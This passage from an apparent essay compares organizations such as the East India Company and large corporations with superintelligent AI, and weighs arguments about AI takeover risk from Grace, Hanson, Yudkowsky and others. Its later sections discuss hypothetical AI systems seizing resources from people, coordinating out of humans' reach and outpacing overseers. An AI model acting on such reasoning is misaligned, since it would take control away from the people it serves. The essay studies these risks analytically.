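Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, and then people used less oil and exploration became more expensive. The industry had too much capacity and needed to shrink, but it had plenty of cash. In 1984, the ten largest oil companies had a cash flow of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for the 200 largest firms in one survey. They kept looking for oil, although the estimates Jensen cites for the value of the reserves they found range from under 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent.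 They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon an office equipment maker.

Jensen cites a study of announcements from 1975 to 1981 which found that an oil company's share price tended to fall when the company said it would explore more. Investors already thought the money would be wasted, without the benefit of hindsight, which is evidence that the managers had not simply misjudged the price of oil. *Free Cash Flow and Stockholder Gains in Going Private Transactions* (1989) adds evidence from 263 deals in which buyers took companies off the stock market. Firms with more undistributed cash were more likely to go private, as one would expect from Jensen's theory.

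When owners tried to shrink an oil company, employees whose careers depended on the threatened projects resisted. Jensen thinks such cuts often need a crisis, such as a takeover bid. He also recommends debt, because managers can quietly drop a promise to pay dividends, but lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court if it misses an interest payment. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits Jensen's work with making the governance of American firms more efficient. If so, owners can weaken the pressure to expand by changing incentives, without having to find unambitious managers.

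### Agencies that turn work away

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, argues in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that many agencies don't seek only to grow, and turn down some new tasks even when they come with money. Their heads often prefer a smaller job that is clearly theirs to a larger one that brings rivals, critics and conflicting demands. The Federal Bureau of Investigation under J. Edgar Hoover stayed out of drug enforcement for decades, although the work would have brought more agents and money. Drug cases expose agents to bribes, and a scandal could have damaged the Bureau's reputation and invited outsiders to interfere. The Kirkus review of *The Investigators*, Wilson's earlier book on federal agents, mentions Hoover's wish to keep his men from temptation and lists autonomy and protection from critics among managers' concerns.

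Wilson's evidence counts against Niskanen's original theory, but not against the idea that agencies seek power, because autonomy is also a kind of power and Hoover gave up resources to keep it. An agency that behaves this way is unlikely to take over other agencies, but it may be very hard to correct. We might miss this problem if we judged an agency's ambition by its budget.

According to a summary by the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, Wilson's book attributes the inflexibility of many agencies more to the political system than to the people who run them. When any failure may bring a hearing, a new rule or a lawsuit, a cautious official has good reason to turn down risky work.

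### States that fought and states that vanished

Selection requires rivals, some of which fail. The clearest case may be the states of Europe, which spent centuries conquering one another. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) starts from the fact that no government stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself. States that do this badly suffer, and the others copy whatever worked. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, other European powers set up general staffs like Prussia's. States come to resemble one another in this way even if their rulers have little in common.

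Waltz assumes that states want at least to survive, and he thinks their first concern is to keep their position, because a state that grows too strong gives the others a reason to unite against it. His theory therefore does not imply that every state wants as much power as it can get. He also observes that states die much less often than firms. Selection is thus a weaker explanation of how states behave today, and the theory has to rely more on imitation, which requires somebody to look at a rival and draw a conclusion.

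The historical sociologist Charles Tilly described the period when states did die. In 1975 he estimated that Europe had about five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. A ruler who went to war needed taxes to pay his soldiers, so he set up offices to assess and collect the taxes and courts to settle the resulting disputes. Rulers who did this well could field larger armies and absorb neighbors who did not. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argues that nobody designed the main parts of the modern state, which were mostly by-products of preparing for war.

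The rulers in Tilly's account sought power and planned their wars, but they didn't plan the tax-collecting, record-keeping state that resulted, or a continent on which only such states were left. Factors other than war also affected which states survived. Some territories changed hands through marriage or inheritance, and some small states survived because two large neighbors each preferred them to a common border.

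### The East India Company's conquests

All three mechanisms were at work in the English East India Company. A royal charter of 1600 gave it the sole English right to trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. By the 1850s it governed most of India, directly or through dependent princes, and had an army of more than 200,000 men.

Shareholders elected twenty-four directors, who met in London. Governors and their councils ran the main settlements at Bombay, Madras and Calcutta. A letter took about six months to reach India by sea, so a governor who asked for permission could expect to wait a year for the answer.

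The East India Company's directors in London did not always want peace. In the 1680s, when Josiah Child led them, the Company fought the Mughal Empire and lost. Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that it had behaved like a government from early on, making laws and raising taxes in its settlements. But most directors in the eighteenth century wanted trade and dividends, and saw wars mainly as an expense.

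The conquest of Bengal began with decisions made in India. In 1756 the province's ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured Calcutta. The council at Madras sent Robert Clive to retake it, which he did in January 1757 with the help of a naval squadron. Clive and a small committee in Calcutta then went further and conspired with local bankers and one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar, to put Mir Jafar on the throne. At the battle of Plassey that June, a large part of the ruler's army stood aside. News of the battle reached the East India Company's directors in London months later.

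For his part in the conspiracy, Clive received gifts worth about £234,000, a huge fortune at the time. A House of Commons committee later calculated that Company men in Bengal had taken more than £2 million in presents between 1757 and 1765. Their official salaries were small, and most lived by trading on their own account, but changing the ruler of Bengal was more profitable than either. The Calcutta council replaced Mir Jafar in 1760 and brought him back in 1763, and its members collected presents both times.

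Mir Qasim, whom they had installed in between, quarreled with them largely because British private traders refused to pay his customs duties. The Company defeated him and his allies at Buxar in 1764. The next year, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. From then on, the governors could pay for an army out of Indian taxes instead of depending on London.

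The directors accepted the taxes, but in the late 1760s they told Calcutta that they wanted no territory in that part of India beyond these three provinces. They warned that if the Company went further, one acquisition would lead to another until only the conquest of the whole country seemed safe. Meanwhile, the shareholders voted themselves a higher dividend based on the new revenue.

By 1772 the Company was close to bankruptcy and asked the government for a loan. Parliament used the opportunity to pass the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general in Calcutta with authority over the other settlements' decisions to go to war. Bombay's council still made a treaty in 1775 without consulting the governor-general, and it led to war with the Marathas, a powerful confederacy in western and central India. The India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, made up of government ministers,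 to supervise the Company's directors. It also declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", and forbade the governor-general to start a war without orders from London.

The act made an exception for defense. He could fight if an enemy had attacked the British or their allies, or was preparing to. But people in India judged whether an enemy was preparing to attack, and some of them wanted a war.

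Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, took full advantage of this. He justified his attack on Mysore in 1799 by citing its ruler's dealings with France, then at war with Britain, and the minister in charge of the Board of Control supported him. Elsewhere he relied heavily on subsidiary alliances, which usually worked as follows.

1. An Indian ruler accepted Company troops for his protection and agreed to pay for them.
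2. The payments were heavy, and he fell behind.
3. The Company took some of his land instead of the money.
4. It now had a longer border to defend and a new neighbor to worry about, which was a reason to seek another alliance.

In 1801, for example, the ruler of Awadh gave up about half his territory. Wellesley went on to fight the Marathas, and the Company's debts in India more than doubled while he was in office. The directors finally had him replaced, and his successor was told to make peace, but the Company kept most of the land. Similarly, in 1843 the directors condemned the conquest of Sind as unjust, but Sind remained British.

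Parliament took over the Company in stages. It ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its commerce in 1833. The Company then governed India on the Crown's behalf and paid its shareholders out of Indian taxes. Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown in 1858, after the rebellion of 1857, and the Company dissolved in 1874. The Company's conquests had continued under control from London, and some of the largest came after 1784, while a board of ministers supervised it.

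### Who planned the conquest of India

People in India planned nearly all the separate steps of the expansion. Clive's committee chose a new ruler, bargained with him and timed its attack. Wellesley's plans covered much of the subcontinent, and he meant Britain to be the strongest power there, so the expansion did have a planner during his seven years in office.

Nobody planned the East India Company's whole expansion from Plassey to the 1850s. Clive could not have known about Wellesley's alliances, and the men who wanted presents from Mir Jafar weren't trying to found an empire. The incentives of the Company's officers kept leading to wars, because a successful war could make an officer rich while shareholders and Indian taxpayers bore most of the cost. Selection also helped the Company grow, since after 1765 it had the taxes of one of India's richest regions and could absorb defeats that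 would have ruined a rival.

London, Calcutta and Bombay often worked against one another, so this was not distributed planning. The empire was largely what Mintzberg and Waters call an emergent strategy, made up of many deliberate ones.

The directors saw where things were heading, and their warning described the whole process decades before it was complete. They failed to stop it because their orders arrived late, the men who received the orders had strong reasons to find exceptions, and the directors rarely gave back what those men had won.

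## How organizations resemble and differ from a superintelligence

The East India Company was very powerful and very slow. Writers who call corporations a kind of artificial intelligence tend to emphasize their reach, while critics of the idea tend to emphasize their slowness.

### Artificial intelligences we already have

Kuipers uses a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. A robot may do this with cameras and motors, and a corporation does it through its staff, who read sales figures and sign contracts. Corporations also store knowledge, set goals and make plans. Kuipers concludes that they are intelligent agents, as are unions, churches and governments.

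In 2012, he thought the risk of robots taking over was very small and wanted people to worry about corporations instead. He thinks corporations have a drive to survive because competition removes those that fail to protect their wealth, while a robot may or may not have such a drive. Corporations also have no fixed lifespan, so their money can earn compound interest for longer than any person lives. In his darkest scenario, people are in no danger of extinction but live like chickens and dairy cows. He doesn't think this is inevitable. He reads American law as allowing directors to consider employees and the public if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests.

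Kuipers denies that corporations have a conscience or an imagination of their own. Apple, for instance, relied on Steve Jobs to picture products that didn't exist yet. This is in tension with the claim that corporations plan, because planning also requires imagining things that haven't happened. If the members supply the imagination, they also do much of the planning.

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a December 2017 talk, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He compared them to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its only goal is to have more of them. Firms make different products, such as cars or beer, but they all need revenue, since a firm without it goes bust or gets bought. They usually earn it by selling what they make, but sometimes they change their surroundings instead,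 as when car makers pay lobbyists to get laws that favor driving.

Stross admits that the car industry alone is not a pure paperclip maximizer. He asks his audience to consider it together with oil companies, road builders and insurers, as a system that kills about 1.25 million people a year. But nobody runs that system or can set a goal for it, so it is more like a market than a firm. The comparison with a single goal-seeking AI is therefore weakest for the system in which Stross finds the most harm.

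Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says that such an AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He thinks corporations lack it too. The people who run them have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He suspects that technology executives imagine a ruthless AI because they run ruthless companies.

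The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts much of the likeness. For example, Facebook's employees know that people value friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. He denies, however, that the likeness makes fears of AI baseless. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody takes this as proof that the plants can't be built. Alexander is right about this, but his reply doesn't refute Chiang's complaint about corporations.

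The political theorist David Runciman makes the most careful version of the analogy in *The Handover* (2023), because he claims less. He begins with Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an "artificial man" and compared it to a watch. Runciman asks whether the state is a robot, an algorithm or a thinking machine, and concludes that it is an artificial agent. In his view, it can act on a scale no person could, but it is no smarter than the people in it. He calls this "superagency" and distinguishes it from superintelligence.

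Runciman considers modern states and corporations machine-like mainly because people can reproduce them almost anywhere. He writes that Denmark and South Korea have little in common besides this modern blueprint, so it must help to explain why both are rich. He calls the resulting change in human life over the past two centuries the First Singularity. According to a review excerpted in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, he also compares the state to a general AI, which serves many purposes, and the corporation to a narrow one.

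Oliver Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, objects that Runciman's book never properly defines "artificial" and uses it as though it meant "collective". He also doubts that replication is new, since feudalism spread across much of the world. The first objection is more serious. If every collective is artificial, then a string quartet is artificial too, and we learn nothing about AI by calling a corporation artificial. The objection doesn't affect the idea of superagency, because an organization can have enormous power and quite ordinary judgment however we define "artificial".

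### Three ways to outthink people

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives his condition that their joint performance must vastly exceed that of any current system across many very general domains.
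- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better, roughly as people think better than other animals.

A large company resembles the collective form of superintelligence more than the other forms. The educational site AISafety.info gives designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once as examples of what companies can do. However, a company does not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires a collective superintelligence to surpass current systems, including companies.

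An organization lacks the speed of a superintelligence. As AISafety.info notes, no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as fast as anyone else would, but the company's own intelligence went into hiring and training that employee, perhaps months earlier. The guide also reports Bostrom's estimate that electronic components can run ten million times faster than neurons.

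AISafety.info also argues that an organization lacks a superintelligence's quality of thought. It doubts that ten thousand average physicists could have invented general relativity, though nobody can test this. A real company would also try to hire Einstein, which would raise the company to his level on the problem, but not obviously beyond his level.

Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms could eventually build the others. A company could therefore create a superintelligence without being one.

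### Designing an airliner and playing Go

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, compares corporations with superintelligences in more detail in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He mainly distinguishes tasks that many people can share from tasks that they can't.

Aircraft design is his example of the first kind, since separate teams can each work on a part. Boeing can therefore design a far better airliner than its best engineer could alone. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gives SpaceX's rockets as a similar example. He adds that being superhuman at one task isn't enough to make something a superintelligence, because a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

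To illustrate the second kind, Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, when no program could yet beat the top professionals. The company could find its strongest player and let her choose the moves. It could give her assistants, but he doubts they would lift her play far above her own level, so the company would lose to the world champion. Weaker players can't combine their skill to match a stronger player the way riveters can combine their labor to build ships faster.

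Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. He says companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executives. Outsiders sometimes see a mistake at once, and the share price falls. Jensen's oil companies, whose shares tended to drop when they announced more exploration, fit this pattern. But Yudkowsky offers no measurements, and a company's blunders are easier to notice than the blunders its committees prevented.

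### Why more people don't make a company quicker

Most projects include some steps that have to wait for others. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that must be done in sequence. If 90 people split the other 90 days of work perfectly, the project takes 11 days, and even with a million people it takes more than 10.

Miles explains the limit with two terms from computer networking. Throughput is the amount of work a system completes in a given time, and latency is how long a single item takes. A disk sent by mail can carry far more data per day than an old dial-up line, but the first byte arrives days later. Companies can likewise have superhuman throughput, but their latency can't be lower than that of the people a decision has to pass through, and it is usually much higher.

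Miles thinks people can control corporations in large part because corporations act slowly enough that even governments sometimes react in time. An AI system could combine high throughput with low latency.

### Choosing the best idea

A company can still improve its strategy by asking many people for ideas and using the best one. Miles illustrates this with a model in which the quality of a person's ideas varies at random around an average of 100. If the standard deviation is 20, so that about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120, the average quality of the best idea rises as more people are asked, as follows.

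| People who each suggest one idea | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | about 228 |

Going from 10 people to 100 adds 19 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 15. Each tenfold increase in people adds less than the one before.

Miles considers even this too optimistic, for two reasons. People in the same company have read the same reports and tend to make the same suggestions. If half of the variation in quality came from what they all share, the best of 1,000 ideas would average 146 instead of 165. The model also works only if the company recognizes the best idea.

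His example of an idea that people might not recognize comes from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, the program played a stone where professionals would not normally think of playing. A commentator took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the most important moves in the game. If an employee of the imaginary Go company had proposed it, her managers would probably have turned it down. So a company's strategy is limited by the judgment of the people who choose among the proposals, however many proposals they receive.

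### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky and Miles both cite a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a World team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The game began in June and ended in October, when the World team resigned after Kasparov's 62nd move.

The team chose each move by the following steps.

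1. Kasparov's move appeared on a website run by Microsoft, and the team had a day to answer it.
2. Four young players whom the organizers had appointed as advisers studied the position, and each could recommend a reply.
3. Members argued about the options on a public message board, often with the help of chess programs.
4. Everyone could vote, and the move with the most votes was played.

One adviser, the 15-year-old American champion Irina Krush, also gathered the best analysis from the message board, compared it with her own and that of strong players she knew, and published the result. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On the 58th move her analysis reached the website too late and the voters picked a different reply from the one she favored, and the World resigned a few days later.

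Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Playing alone, none of the four advisers could have expected to trouble him for so long, so the team seems to have played well above the level of its best-known members. This counts against Yudkowsky's guess about Go. A chess move is a single decision, but the work of checking what might follow each candidate move is fairly easy to divide among people.

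The result also shows how much the team depended on one person to combine its analysis. A plain vote among thousands of amateurs would probably have lost much sooner. We can't tell how much of the team's strength came from its members and how much from their computers. The slow pace also suited a large group, because the message board would have been useless at a few minutes per move.

### Groups and individuals in the laboratory

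AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* cites an early experiment, from 1932, in which Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning puzzles to individuals and to groups of four. Three of 21 individuals solved one of the puzzles, compared with three of five groups.

The groups could have achieved this result without reasoning better together. If one person in seven can solve a puzzle, 46 percent of groups of four will contain at least one solver. Those groups will succeed as long as the other members accept the solver's answer. Psychologists call this standard "truth wins", and groups have to beat it to show that their members gained something from thinking together.

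In strategic games, where the best choice depends on what others do, the usual starting point is a review by Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher, *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (2012). They conclude that groups generally choose more as game theory predicts for players who reason well and care only about their own earnings. The research includes these experiments:

- Taking the pot. Two sides alternate in deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. Game theory tells a selfish player to take at once, because the other side will otherwise take first. Gary Bornstein and colleagues found in 2004 that groups of three stopped earlier than individuals, though neither stopped at once.
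- Guessing a number. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. Kocher and Matthias Sutter found in 2005 that groups of three began no better than individuals but learned faster, and earned more when the two competed directly.
- Keeping out a rival. An established firm can set its output so as to persuade a possible rival to stay away. David Cooper and John Kagel found in 2005 that teams of two played more strategically than individuals, and in the harder versions beat the truth-wins standard.

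Players who choose as game theory predicts do not always earn more. Two groups that distrust each other will end the first game early, and both may leave with less money than two trusting people would.

In a 2013 study, Sutter, Simon Czermak and Francesco Feri estimated that teams of three played strategically 62 percent of the time, and individuals 40 percent. But at that individual rate, 78 percent of randomly drawn teams of three would include at least one strategic player. By this rough comparison, some teams with a good strategist failed to follow her.

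The pattern doesn't hold in every game. Wieland Müller and Fangfang Tan had groups and individuals play firms that chose in turn how much to produce. Groups and individuals hardly differed in markets that ran only once, but in repeated markets groups strayed further from the game-theoretic prediction than individuals.

Researchers also disagree about what makes some groups perform better than others. In a 2010 study described by AI Impacts, Anita Woolley and colleagues tested groups on tasks ranging from visual puzzles to checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and their performance depended more on how members coordinated than on the members' average or highest intelligence. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tried to replicate the finding in 2017 and concluded that members' intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. In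 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled data from 1,356 groups and again found that how members worked together mattered more. If they are right, companies have more room to improve at strategy than Yudkowsky allows.

These experiments mostly used small groups of students who worked together for an hour or two. They show that a small group often reasons better than one person, and occasionally better than its best member would alone. We can infer little from them about an organization of ten thousand employees, and none of them shows a group finding a strategy that no individual could have found.

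### Improvement, copies and cooperation

A company can retrain its staff and reorganize its departments, but it can't redesign the brains that do most of its thinking. Yudkowsky adds that companies show little interest even in the improvements they could make. Few have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. He suspects this is because the forecasts embarrass managers. An AI system, by contrast, might be able to rework its own algorithms, and each improvement could help it find the next.

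A company also can't grow by copying a brilliant engineer, the way a program can be copied with its skills intact. It has to find and train someone similar, and the two engineers then have to explain their ideas to each other in meetings. Yudkowsky also expects that a superintelligence could enlarge a single mind, which would let it solve problems that are too big for one person and hard to divide among several.

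He expects the copies to cooperate perfectly, whereas employees want promotions and quarrel over budgets. But the copies' cooperation depends on their goals. Two copies of a program would compete for the same computers if each aimed to become the world's best chess player. Copies may also share blind spots. In Miles's model, a thousand advisers who always made the same suggestion would do no better than one.

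### Members who have to live in the same world

A company is made up of people who care about things other than its success. Yudkowsky gives the example of killing a rival's chief executive. The company might benefit, but the employees who arranged the murder would go to prison and receive only a small part of the gain. He grants that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths toward the outside world, but their directors would refuse to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips.

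Human members protect outsiders less reliably than this suggests, because the safeguard is strongest against harms that would reach the members themselves. The East India Company's officers profited from its wars, so they had much less reason to object to the conquest of Bengal than to the end of humanity.

Companies also face rivals and governments whose members think about as fast and as well as their own. A superintelligence might face no one who can match it in this way. Yudkowsky imagines an AI project only two months ahead of the next one. If its system started to improve itself at electronic speed, two months could be enough to gain a decisive lead.

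### What changes when the staff are AI systems

Miles leaves companies that use AI out of his comparison because including them would make it circular. But a company could replace its employees with AI one department at a time while keeping its charter and customers. Some of the differences between the company and a superintelligence would disappear, while others would depend on how good the AI was.

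| Property | Large organization | Superintelligence, as usually described | Effect of AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that divides into parts | Far beyond any person | Far beyond any organization | Gap narrows, since extra workers cost less |
| Speed on steps that must follow one another | No faster than its people | Far faster than people | Gap closes, except where work waits for people or physical events |
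| Strategic judgment | Roughly that of its best decision-makers, sometimes better | Beyond any person's | Gap closes only if the AI systems have better judgment or combine it better |
| Self-improvement | Can reorganize, but can't redesign its members' minds | Can rework its own algorithms | Gap narrows if the staff can retrain or modify their successors |
| Copying | Has to hire and train | Can duplicate a skilled mind | Gap closes, subject to the supply of computers |
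| Internal cooperation | Private incentives and rivalry | Copies with a common goal | Gap narrows if the copies' goals don't conflict |
| Members' interests | Members need a livable world and may refuse orders | No human members | Difference disappears, and a safeguard with it |
| Outside checks | Rivals and governments of similar speed | May outpace everyone else | Checks weaken if the others lack comparable AI |

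## What the record of organizations implies for AI risk

Corporations have existed for more than four hundred years, and none has taken control of humanity. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) uses this fact against the argument that advanced AI probably will. She says that the argument, with very few changes, also applies to corporations, where it implies a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

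### The argument rewritten for corporations

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, put together the standard case for AI risk from many conversations with people who worry about AI. She restates each of its three premises with corporations as the subject.

| Premise | About AI | About corporations |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed, partly because such systems are useful | Any corporation is likely to be goal-directed, partly because this is profitable |
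| II | The future it wants will probably be about as bad as an empty universe | The same, since nobody can give a corporation exactly the goals people have |
| III | If most such systems have bad goals, they will probably take the future out of human hands, quickly or gradually | The same, since corporations are far more intelligent than single people and gather resources more easily |

Premise I applies easily to corporations, since many boards set profit targets and act on them. Some of the original support for it is about machine learning, which isn't how corporations are made, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on that support.

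Premise II looks about as strong for corporations as for AI. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, let alone how to make a company pursue it. A company that aimed only to maximize revenue might do well for a while, then gain enough influence to raise revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. If premise III is also true of corporations, we would expect them to be taking over.

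Few people believe that corporations are taking over from humans. Grace accepts that corporations seek power and cause problems, but she thinks people and other organized groups can keep these problems under control. A defender of the argument for AI risk could reply that the takeover is slow, and Kuipers, who worries that people may end up living like farm animals, might agree. Anyone who finds this far-fetched but still accepts the argument about AI has to reject one of the premises about corporations and explain why the matching premise about AI is still true.

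Grace mentions three possible explanations: corporations are made up of people, who can rein them in; they aren't smart enough; or they aren't coherent enough, meaning they don't consistently pursue one goal. She argues that anyone who gives such an explanation must add it to the original argument. That changes what the argument has to prove. In her outline, a superhuman system need only be somewhat more capable than the most capable human. If corporations are safe because they aren't smart enough, the argument needs a much more capable system, and some evidence that people will build it before they learn to control it.

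If incoherence makes corporations safe, it may make some AI systems safe too. Grace thinks many useful AI systems may push toward a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. An AI system might try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, for example, without ever considering a plan to manipulate everybody's brains. Customers may even prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

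Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### A premise about growth

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, replied to Grace in 2022. They would rest the argument for AI risk on the claim that people will keep building more capable AI systems until some could overpower humanity. They expect this because people want things that are very hard to get, such as an end to all disease, and because competition makes other goals harder over time. For example, an election is harder to win against an opponent who also has a powerful AI system.

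Some argue that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity because each contains relatively few people. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million employees, or roughly one in four thousand people worldwide. A company might still be dangerous if its members coordinated extremely well, but they only partly share its aims, and coordinating them takes a lot of effort.

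This meets Grace's challenge because it uses a specific difference as a premise. But the premise is now a forecast about whether AI systems will outpace everyone who might restrain them. A soldier with rifles and missiles is far more dangerous than one with a sword, but still can't conquer a country alone, because other soldiers have the same weapons. People might likewise use AI systems to keep other AI systems in check. One of the two men agreed that this was important, and thought it depended on whether methods for supervising AI with AI would work well enough.

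### Law and competition

The economist Robin Hanson thinks competition has kept corporations in check and will do the same for AI. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he observes that people mostly hurt one another through roles such as employer, landlord and soldier, and that competition limits the harm. A tenant can leave a bad landlord, and other armies can oppose an aggressive one. He expects that as AI systems take over these roles, they will have AI competitors, and people will have AI advisers.

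A taxi firm that uses AI to schedule its cars would soon notice if passengers were left waiting, and could replace the system. An AI system that ran the whole firm or an army might do more damage before anyone could cut off its supplies. Hanson calls this a coup and says people already know how to deal with coups. If the managers of one firm stop obeying its owners, other firms are in little danger.

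*AI Risk Again* (2023) says that large organizations are in effect "super-intelligences" and that competition keeps them tolerable. It measures how well people control them by rents, meaning the benefits that leaders take at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. AI leaders might take more because they would be faster than people and harder to understand, but it suggests that people could live with two or even four times the present level. For example, if managers now take 5 percent of what a firm earns, AI managers might take 10 or 20 percent, and the owners could still get richer as the economy grew.

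Law matters as much as competition in his account. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares a future with very capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. A retiree needs the locals to respect her property but doesn't much need them to share her values. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people, people could live comfortably on their savings even though they no longer ran the world.

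All this assumes that many firms improve AI gradually and none gets far ahead. Hanson accepts that a single project could in principle find, by chance, an innovation that made it stronger than the rest of the world combined. But the project would have to keep the innovation from its rivals, manage an enormous and fast-growing operation, and have aims of its own that its owners' tests had missed. He thinks this is possible but very unlike anything in the history of technology.

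*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that controlling a group of people tells us very little about controlling something much more intelligent than any person or organization. Hanson answered in the comments that an AI system's great intelligence can't explain why its owners would fail to notice its early growth, when it wasn't yet so intelligent. This is a good answer about noticing, but owners may hear a warning and not act on it, as Intel's managers did with the reports from Japan.

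### Whom the law would protect

Hanson expects legal and social incentives to protect people even if AI systems hold most of the hard power. Carlsmith objects that this takes too much for granted, since a threat of punishment works only if somebody can carry it out.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson writes that working adults could gang up on retired people, kill them and take their property. He says fear of punishment and disapproval does more to prevent this than kindness does. The attackers would also have to worry that one successful grab would make the next one easier, and that they could be its victims. He concedes that such "grabby" revolutions have happened and could happen again, with or without AI.

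Hanson's example of retirees is only partly reassuring, because most workers expect to retire one day and many have retired parents, whereas an AI system has no prospect of becoming human. His argument therefore has to rely on the fear that one seizure of property would lead to another.

Guive's *The case for AI property rights* illustrates this idea with Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a civil war. But owners everywhere would then wonder who was next, and would work and invest less. If a group of AI systems robbed humanity, each would have similar reasons to worry about the others.

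The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the opposite view. Its page *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* points out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he would steal from his neighbors. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, and so make agreements that people couldn't join. The page compares a world owned by people but run by AI systems to a city where mice legally own most of the property and make the decisions. We can't say when the people of that city would stop obeying the mice, but we can be fairly sure that they would.

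History gives this reply some support. Nazi Germany took homes and businesses from Jews while its courts went on enforcing contracts between other Germans. European powers often respected one another's claims in Africa while ignoring those of the people who lived there. Robbing one group need not make property insecure for everyone if the groups are easy to tell apart, and people and machines may be very easy to tell apart. Hanson doubts that AI systems would unite against people. They will start out serving particular people and firms, and may have little in common beyond being AI systems.

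Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think the law has to change before it can help reduce AI risk. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they model people and AI systems under today's law as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by trying to disempower the other, no matter what the other side does, even though the conflict would be very destructive. They would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can, so that both sides would lose the gains from a long series of small trades if they fought.

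The proposal depends on what people have to offer. Suppose an AI system gains 1 unit a year from trading with people, and each year there is a 95 percent chance that the trade continues into the next. On average the trade brings it 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units, so trading is better for it than seizing resources worth 10. But if machines improve until people's contribution is worth only 0.2 units a year, the trade is worth 4 units and seizure becomes the better choice, unless the system also risks retaliation.

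### What states have done

Jenner and Treutlein's point about size applies less to governments, which are a better test than companies of what powerful organizations do. The governments of the United States and China are far larger and more powerful than any company, and they can tax and conscript people who disagree with them. Governments are also one of the main constraints on companies. No government would knowingly let a company keep nuclear weapons, and the East India Company had its own army only until Parliament took over.

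Estimates of how many people governments have killed vary greatly. Rudolph Rummel, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, counted unarmed people whom governments killed intentionally. He first put the total for 1900 to 1999 at 174 million, then raised it to 262 million by adding 38 million for China and 50 million for the colonies. His earlier figure for the colonies was 870,000, which shows how uncertain these totals are. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) cites the economist Charles Anderton's much lower estimate of more than 84 million civilian deaths in genocides and mass killings since 1900. Even this is more than twice the roughly 36 million combatants who died in wars.

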